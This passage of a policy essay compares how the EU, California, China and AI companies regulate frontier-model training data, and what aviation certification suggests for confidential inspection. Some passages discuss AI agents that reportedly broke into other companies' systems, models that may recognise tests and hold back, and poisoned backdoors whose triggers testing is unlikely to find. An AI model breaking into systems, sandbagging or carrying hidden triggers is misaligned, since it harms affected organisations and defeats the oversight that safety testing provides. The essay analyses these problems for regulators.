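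The Code gives these as examples and does not require them. A developer that signs the Code must identify and reduce systemic risks, but it can do so through refusal training and monitoring without changing its pretraining data. The Code also doesn't set a maximum miss rate for filters, or anything similar.

### The first enforcement

The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher of those two amounts is the maximum fine for failing to publish the training summary.

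The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The requests contained questions about general compliance, plus extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies.

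In the first requests sent under the AI Act, training data came up mainly in questions about copyright. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), a post on a Spanish technology blog, reports that these questions went especially to companies that had not published their training summaries or had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office. The safety questions followed a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating both companies over those incidents, and notes that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. The requests are not public, but press coverage suggests that early enforcement treats training data as a copyright issue and safety as a question of how models behave.

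### Disclosure and safety laws in the United States

California regulates training data and frontier safety in separate laws that barely overlap. AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation on their training data. The law, now codified in Civil Code section 3111, lists twelve items for this documentation, including the sources or owners of the data sets, the number of data points, the period of collection, the date of first use, any cleaning, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The developer must also explain how the data sets further the system's intended purpose, which faintly resembles the link between data and ODD in aviation learning assurance.

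In California's AB 2013, "train" includes testing, validating and fine-tuning, according to ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, so the law covers test data too. But developers only have to provide a "high-level summary" of the data. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that the law doesn't define "high-level" or provide a compliance mechanism. A list of broad categories might satisfy it. The law also exempts any system whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace, even though aviation has gone further than other industries in providing evidence about its data.

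SB 53, California's frontier safety law, took effect on the same day. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths from a single incident. They must also report serious incidents and, when they release a model, summarise their assessment of these risks. The law does not list training data among the things developers must publish.

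New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 follow the same approach and take effect on 1 January 2027. SB 315 also requires annual independent audits from 2028. Laws of this kind cover a developer's training data only if the developer's own framework does.

Federal law has no equivalent yet. Mills describes a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September 2026, which would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Other proposals, including the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would set up government evaluations of frontier models and let officials block dangerous ones. Congress had passed none of them by early December. They focus on evaluating finished models, which makes them closer to SB 53 than to AB 2013.

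### China's numerical limits

China has gone further than anyone else in setting numerical measures for training data. Its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the technical document TC260-003 in February 2024. ETO AGORA's English version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, defines a "sampling qualified rate" as the percentage of samples that contain none of 31 listed risks. A national standard that builds on the document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

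The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) applies to services offered to the public. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an existing data set, the provider checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. After collection, the provider samples the data again and applies the same limit, then filters everything it has kept.

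The standard doesn't fix how large the sample from each source must be, and this matters a good deal. Suppose 8% of a website's pages break the rules and the provider looks at 20 of them. The site passes if the sample contains no bad pages or just one:

0.92²⁰ + 20 × 0.08 × 0.92¹⁹ ≈ 52%

So a source well over the limit would get through about half the time.

An appendix on assessment is more specific, although it is for reference only. An assessor manually checks at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. The assessor also runs software over at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass. At a minute per item, the manual check takes about 67 hours for each type, which is little work for a company that trains large models. The manual check is also fairly precise. If 4% of the sample fails, the true share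 is probably between 3.4% and 4.6%, whether the corpus holds a million documents or a billion.

But 4% of a corpus the size of Qwen3's would be about 1.4 trillion tokens. A percentage test is also very unlikely to detect poisoning. If 250 of 3.2 billion documents are poisoned, a sample of 4,000 has about a 0.03% chance of including any of them. The software would examine around 25 of the 250, but it looks for forbidden content, which a poisoned page may not contain. The standard separately requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off), but it does not explain how.

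For traceability, the standard requires a provider to have collection records for data it gathers itself, contracts for data it buys and authorisation for user conversations. The provider may not use purchased data if the seller can't vouch for their source and quality. The appendix requires an assessor to check at least 1,000 self-collected items for records such as a timestamp and a source. If every item has them, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all self-collected items lack records. This is a real test of traceability, but it is much narrower than EASA's requirements because it covers only collection, not each later operation on the data.

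The content rules have little to do with completeness or with the dangers that frontier frameworks cover. The standard calls for several sources for each language and each type of data, but it doesn't define a domain that the data should cover. The 31 risks include obscenity, discrimination and breaches of privacy and copyright, but also harm to the "national image" and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. None is specifically about help with making biological weapons. The standard shows that a government can write a sampling rule for a huge corpus, and that such a rule can also be used for political censorship.

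"GB/T" marks a standard as recommended, not compulsory. This one still has influence because it supports the filing that public services must make with the authorities, and because companies including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it. Its English translators consider it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are while Chinese developers compete so fiercely. A companion standard, GB/T 45652, specifically covers pretraining and fine-tuning data. *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that China finalised the standard in April 2025 but that CSET had not seen a public copy of the full text.

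### What company frameworks use as thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to tests and safeguards. Companies revise these policies often, but the main ones share this structure. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "critical capability levels" for similar dangers, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has its own thresholds.

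Each company tests a model for the relevant ability. If the model reaches a threshold, or might, the company has to strengthen its protections, such as security for the weights, refusal training, monitoring or limits on who has access. In their 2025 versions, none of the three frameworks sets a quality standard for pretraining data or makes a release depend on tracing where the data came from, although OpenAI and Anthropic have both worked on filtering their data.

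The table compares these instruments with EASA's guidance.

| Instrument | Must the developer describe its data? | Is there a quality standard? | Must the data be traceable? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 (guidance) | Yes | Yes, measured against the ODD | Yes, through every operation | EASA, during approval |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 (high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes | Yes, measured against the intended purpose | Origin and preparation only | The provider or an independent body, then authorities |
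| EU AI Act, Article 53 (general-purpose models) | Yes, in confidence and in a public summary | No | Provenance in general terms | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, on a standard form | No, but filtering is an example of a safeguard | Provenance in general terms | AI Office |
| California AB 2013 | Yes, in a public summary | No | Sources or owners, and dates | No dedicated mechanism |
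| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Only if its framework does | Only if its framework does | Only if its framework does | State authorities, plus auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 (recommended) | Yes, in internal records | Yes, numerical limits on forbidden content | Collection records, contracts and authorisations | The provider, in support of official filing |
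| Company frameworks (2025 versions) | No | No | No | Mostly the company |

### The case for regulating by capability tests

SB 53 and the company frameworks focus on what models can do because the harm comes from those capabilities. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous whether it learned from a textbook, a synthetic document or its own attempts during reinforcement learning. Testing the finished model covers all of these, including ways of learning that no data rule anticipated. It also works when the history of the data is lost, as it may be for an older model or one that somebody has downloaded and modified.

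Training data is also sometimes a poor guide to a model's behaviour. A model trained on lists of numbers generated by another model whose outputs favour owls can develop the same preference. Nobody has shown that matching a pretraining corpus to the distribution of use would make a model safer, so a rule requiring it could be expensive and achieve nothing. The FAA makes a similar argument in its objection to aviation's draft standard for machine learning.

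Tests can also focus the burden of regulation on dangerous models, because a capability threshold adds duties only for models that reach it. A data rule applies even to developers whose models can't do anything dangerous.

Data rules also face a political objection, which China's standard makes hard to dismiss. A regulator that decides what a corpus may contain has some control over what information a widely used model contains. A narrow rule about pathogens differs greatly from a rule about the national image, but both require an official definition of forbidden text and the power to check for it. A capability test leaves the choice of training data to the developer.

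### The case for adding evidence about development

Relying on capability tests alone is a problem because a test that finds no dangerous capability can have several explanations. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have failed to bring it out, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Anthropic faced a mild form of this problem in May 2025. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold for weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it released the model under stronger protections. This caution was sensible, but lawmakers can't count on every developer to do the same.

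Hidden triggers are harder still. Suppose an attacker has poisoned a model so that it misbehaves whenever a certain sequence of three tokens appears. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³, or about 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible sequences. A tester who tries a million random prompts of 100 tokens each covers at most 98 million of them. The chance of hitting the trigger is

98,000,000 / (1.25 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 0.00008%

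or less than one in a million. A tester who guesses likely phrases will do better if the attacker chose an ordinary one, but an attacker has no reason to. Evidence about where the data came from at least gives the tester somewhere to start.

Evidence about development can also make a test result mean more. Suppose, with invented figures, that an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. The test detects the ability 80% of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

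(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

If the inspector had first seen good evidence that the developer removed the relevant material from the training data, the starting figure might have been 2%, and the same clean result would have lowered it to about 0.4%. Both kinds of evidence are useful because each compensates for some of the other's errors.

The main disagreement is about how far evidence about the data should lower the starting figure in this calculation. Aviation has never settled this question for ordinary software. For frontier models, the answer depends on the kind of evidence. Experiments have measured how much filtering reduces hazardous knowledge, at least in small models, so an inspector has some basis for adjusting the figure. No comparable measurement exists for good records of sources, and a developer could keep perfect records of a bad corpus. Anyone who wants to add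 process evidence to the law should have to specify which evidence counts and how far it should lower the figure.

Timing strengthens the case for asking developers about their training data. A developer can remove a subject from the pretraining data only before training, but it tests for dangerous abilities once the model exists, when its own staff may already be using it. If a law relies on tests before release, regulators can respond to a bad result by requiring safeguards or blocking the model, but it is too late for the cheaper option of leaving the subject out. Developers have less reason to consider that option if nobody will ask about it.

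Even someone who trusts only tests needs some evidence about training data. If test questions leak into the training data, a safeguard can look better than it is, so nobody can interpret a score without knowing what the developer trained on. Annex XI already covers data for both training and testing, so the AI Office would need no new law to ask a developer how it kept the two apart.

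## Who would inspect proprietary data, and how strictly

A developer that can answer every question about its training data may still have good reasons not to do so in public. Aviation largely avoids this conflict because manufacturers show their evidence to a regulator, and the public sees very little of it.

### What a manufacturer hands over

To get an aircraft design approved in the United States, an applicant must submit the design, along with test reports and calculations that show it meets the rules. For software, the minimum submission under DO-178C is only a plan for meeting the standard, an index that identifies the exact version of the software, and a summary of what the developer did. The developer keeps the source code, reviews and test results but must let the FAA see them. FAA reviewers typically examine a project at four stages, from planning to the finished product, and pick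 items to trace.

The public gets a data sheet with details such as approved engines, weights and speed limits. American law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, and freedom-of-information law exempts confidential commercial information. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, sued the FAA for the technical documents behind its decision to let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again after two crashes. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the FAA could withhold parts of them.

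A regulator of frontier models could copy this arrangement by leaving the training data with the developer and requiring access to it. EASA advises aviation authorities to consider what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and what they can review directly instead of relying on an independent assessment.

### How delegation failed on the 737 MAX

Regulators don't have enough staff to check everything, so they let manufacturers check some of it. EASA approves design organisations, which may then approve minor changes themselves. The FAA authorises units inside companies to approve test plans and find that parts of a design comply with the rules. The units' members act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them. The US transport department's inspector general reported that the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing by November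 2016.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a new flight control function, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died. Late in development, Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds and increased how far it could move the tail's stabiliser, from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general found that Boeing did not submit certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

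The House transportation committee's 2020 report describes a similar failure among Boeing's authorised employees. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, a delay the company considered potentially catastrophic. At least four authorised employees knew of the result, and none reported it to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

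Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and the FAA approves new members of the authorised units. Supervisors who interfere with those members face penalties. The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features. It had already stopped Boeing from issuing final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and it did not let the company resume until September 2025, and then only in alternate weeks.

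A frontier regulator could similarly let a developer's approved employees confirm that hashes match or that a filter ran as recorded. It should probably make the most important judgements itself, such as what counts as hazardous, how much a filter may miss and whether a safety test is independent. Developers would also have to report late changes, such as adding a large batch of synthetic data after the inspection, which would be much like extending MCAS after the safety assessment.

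### What developers have reason to protect

The most valuable trade secrets are probably the mixture and the filters. A rival who learned them could skip months of experiments. A plain list of sources is worth less, since most developers crawl the same web.

Records also create legal risk. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The judge had ruled that training on books could be fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a library was not, so liability depended on where the files came from. In another copyright case, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. The judge called that number "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. A developer that expects lawsuits has a reason to keep poor records unless the law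 requires good ones. A regulator can promise not to give those records to authors' lawyers, but a court may still order the developer to produce them.

Personal data and security are both reasons to inspect the corpus where it is held. Web pages and user conversations contain names, addresses and medical histories, and each extra copy can leak. Attackers also target inspectors. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A regulator that stored several developers' corpora, or their lists of hazardous documents, would be a far more attractive target.

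### The lawsuit over California's AB 2013

Even California's requirement that AI developers publish a high-level summary of their training data has led to a constitutional challenge. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued the state on 29 December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argued that data sets are valuable because they are not public. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments.

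xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement while the case continued. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, PPC Land (2026) reported. xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California replied in July that the law regulates only commercial speech, because it gives consumers facts that help them choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). That label matters because American courts usually apply a looser test when a law makes a business disclose plain facts about its product.

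*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The law therefore remains enforceable. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so a win for California would not end the case.

Confidential inspection should be easier to defend than publication, because the data stay secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. A data inspection law would therefore need to state in advance what the regulator may publish. Applying that case to training data is an inference, and the Ninth Circuit may take a different view of how much protection training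 data deserve.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates what confidential access can and can't achieve. The review concerned the speed of AI research, not training data, but a data inspector would meet many of the same obstacles. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

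Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. The missing material included intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see the conclusion and much of the benchmark analysis, but they have to trust METR's judgement about the rest.

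Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December and arguing that a reason not to publish evidence does not justify withholding it from a committee. The same distinction applies in aviation, but an aviation authority can withhold approval until it sees the evidence.

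METR had no such power. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A developer that can cancel a check or exclude a critical inspector controls the inspection, even if it shares documents generously.

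Even so, private access changed what the public learned. Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier risk report counted a missing survey answer as negative. A data inspector could likewise compare a developer's public summary with its internal records and report any differences without publishing those records.

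Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. She points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control. Her objection is strong for forecasts of that risk but weaker for data checks, such as counting how many of 300 planted documents a filter caught, because a regulator could publish the method, the sample size and the result while keeping the corpus secret.

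Countries also have to decide whose inspections to accept. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, while the US government had not published its own security framework. Aviation authorities often rely on one another's approvals under formal agreements, but after the MAX crashes, EASA carried out its own review before letting the aircraft fly in Europe again.

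### Ways to inspect without publishing

**On-site reviewers.** Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access" and says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. On-site reviewers can ask follow-up questions and notice when a document is missing, but they may also go on to work for the company. During an October assessment, one METR team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

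**Secure query access** lets an inspector search the data without taking a copy. In the *New York Times* case against OpenAI, the publishers used a version of this when their experts searched training data on virtual machines that OpenAI supplied. The experts had spent more than 150 hours searching by November 2024, when OpenAI engineers accidentally erased search data from one machine. A regulator would need its own backups and a log that the developer can't edit.

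Answers to queries can also leak secrets. If one more document enters a collection and a count rises from 812 to 813, the inspector knows that the new document matched the search. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each count, with a typical size of

1 / ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy

With ε at 0.1, the typical error is about ten. An error of that size hardly matters in a count of 8,000 hazardous documents, but an inspector could not tell whether one leaked test question is in the corpus. An inspector looking for individual documents would need exact answers and would have to be bound by a duty of confidentiality.

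**Signed logs of data sets** can show that nobody changed the records later. The developer computes a hash of each document, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash remains. It signs that final hash and gives it to the regulator before training. To prove later that a particular document was in a set of 3.2 billion, the developer needs to supply only

log₂(3.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 32 hashes

or about a kilobyte. Web browsers already rely on logs with this structure to detect wrongly issued security certificates. However, a log can't show that the developer listed all its data, or that it trained the model on the data it listed.

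**Proof of what a model was trained on** is meant to close that gap. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method in which the developer saves checkpoints, the training data and the order in which the data were used. An inspector reruns selected stretches of training and compares the results with the saved checkpoints. The inspector can also test whether the model predicts recently seen text unusually well, as it should if the record is true. In experiments on small language models, the method caught a wide range of attempts to fake the record. But the inspector has to see the data, and checking only a sample can miss tampering. If a developer secretly altered one of 10,000 stretches, an inspector who reran 100 at random would have a 1% chance of including it.

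Zero-knowledge proofs would let the inspector check the training without seeing the data. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, produced such proofs for an image network with 10 million parameters. Each training step took about 15 minutes to prove, while checking the proof took a fraction of a second. A step on a network of that size needs roughly 15 billion arithmetic operations, so the system proved about 17 million operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations, the point at which the EU presumes systemic risk, would take

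10²⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁷) ≈ 6 × 10¹⁷ seconds, or about 19 billion years

A method a million times faster, running on 10,000 machines, would still need about two years. Cryptographers may make gains of that size, but a regulator writing rules now would have to rely on people, queries and logs. Together, these cover some of each other's gaps. The log keeps a fixed record of what the developer declared, queries test its contents, and reviewers on site look for data that the developer left out.

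### A scale tied to capability thresholds

DO-178C requires more independent checks at higher assurance levels. Someone other than the author must check 2 of the 26 objectives at Level D, 5 of 62 at Level C, 18 of 69 at Level B and 30 of 71 at Level A. In EASA's Issue 02, the assurance level likewise helps determine which objectives a developer must meet and which need an independent check. In its paper for the Asian and Pacific directors, EASA adds that the effort should depend on how much people rely on the system. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

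The scale below is an inference from these practices. No regulator has proposed it. Each row adds to the duties in the row above.

| Ability of the model | Evidence about its data | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Well below every capability threshold | Main sources, mixture and collection dates | The developer |
| Near a threshold, or the developer can't rule out that the model has reached it | A signed log, a trail from documents to stored sources, and a search for leaked safety tests | Developer staff outside the training team, with spot checks by the regulator |
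| At a threshold for one hazard, such as help with biological weapons | A declared hazard domain, a measured miss rate for any filter, and test results across the whole domain | Outside reviewers with access on site |
| At the highest threshold for a hazard | The regulator's agreement to the hazard definition before training, and new checks after each major change to the data | The regulator, with no delegation of the main findings |

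Developers have to filter the data before anyone can test the model, so they would need a provisional level based on planned computing power and the abilities of their previous model. Developers near a threshold would be wise to plan for the next level up.

The developer also shouldn't decide alone which row applies. Anthropic and METR looked at much of the same private evidence and differed on whether an early-warning threshold might have been crossed. In aviation, the regulator reviews the assurance level because a lower one saves the applicant a lot of work.

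### One model, many uses

The scale works less well for ordinary failures. Aviation assigns a level to a function, such as displaying the cabin temperature or controlling the tail. A frontier model may write birthday messages for one customer and check drug doses for another. If the regulator assigns a level based on the most critical use, every change to the training data must undergo the strictest checks, even one meant to improve birthday messages. If it assigns a level to each product, the company that supplies the dose checker to a hospital is responsible for training data it has never seen.

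Aircraft computers use partitioning to keep a fault in a less critical program from affecting a critical one on the same machine. Developers can't partition a language model's abilities in this way because those abilities share the same weights. Using a separate model for each critical function would restore the separation, but would give up much of the advantage of a general-purpose model.

A better compromise might be to regulate misuse and reliance separately. Capability thresholds would determine a developer's duties for dangerous abilities, whatever product people use to reach them. Makers of critical products would have to test their own functions, with lighter duties if a person or conventional program fully checks each answer. Such checks justify lighter duties for a drug dose that a pharmacist recalculates, but not for weapons advice, which becomes more dangerous when someone checks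 it carefully. Even then, an error from pretraining could reach thousands of low-risk products without triggering strict scrutiny of its source.

### Cost, staff and delay

Aviation suggests how large the burden could be. The FAA's acting administrator told the Senate in 2019 that certifying the 737 MAX had taken five years and 110,000 hours of FAA staff time. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 1,100 hours, at 40 hours a week. The jobs are very different, but the hundredfold gap suggests that a few visiting experts can't come close to aviation's level of scrutiny.

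Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of the EU's proposed high-risk rules in a 2021 study for the European Commission. For an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, they put compliance at €29,277, including €2,763 for the training data requirements, or 1.6% of the development cost. A company without a quality management system would pay another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. These figures come from a model of ordinary business software, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of compliance for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

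The inspection would cost roughly $770,000 if reviewers spent a minute on each of 300,000 filtered documents and 15 minutes on each of 600 trails. That is 5,150 hours of work at an assumed $150 an hour. OpenAI's chief executive has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, so the inspection would have added less than 1%. Covering several hazards, or hiring specialists in each, could multiply the inspection cost several times. The estimate also excludes the developer's own work to build the records, which may well cost more than the inspection.

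Twenty people could finish those 5,150 hours in about six and a half weeks. Much of that work need not delay release, because reviewers can examine the pretraining corpus while the model trains. Reinforcement learning data is harder to review before release, because much of it doesn't exist until late in the process. METR published its view of the models Anthropic had on 15 July just over 16 weeks after that date. A review that slow can't be a condition for releasing the current model, though it is useful for improving the next model's safeguards.

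### Large firms and open models

Fixed costs favour large companies. A $770,000 inspection adds less than 1% to the cost of a $100 million training run but 77% to the cost of a $1 million one. Incumbents could also press for rules that suit their own record-keeping, and only a few consultancies may have the expertise to help other companies comply.

Tying the duties to capability removes much of this burden, because most small developers' models are well below the thresholds. The difficult case is a small company that reaches a threshold cheaply, perhaps by training on a larger model's outputs. Its model is as dangerous as a large company's, so an exemption based on revenue would be hard to justify on safety grounds. The regulator could instead pay for the inspection or provide free tools for hashing and tracing data. It could also set fees by revenue, so that large developers cover more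 of the cost.

Developers of open models can't monitor users or withdraw a model once they release its weights, so a rule that demands either would amount to a ban. Rules about training data suit them better. The makers of OLMo and Apertus already publish more about their data than any closed developer, and outsiders can check it for free.

Many developers who publish their models' weights keep their training data secret, and full disclosure would expose them to the same copyright claims as anyone else. They should be able to choose between publishing the data and letting an inspector examine it confidentially. Volunteers who modify a downloaded model need an even lighter rule, perhaps a record of the data they added and a link to the original model, because they cannot trace training data that the original developer never released.
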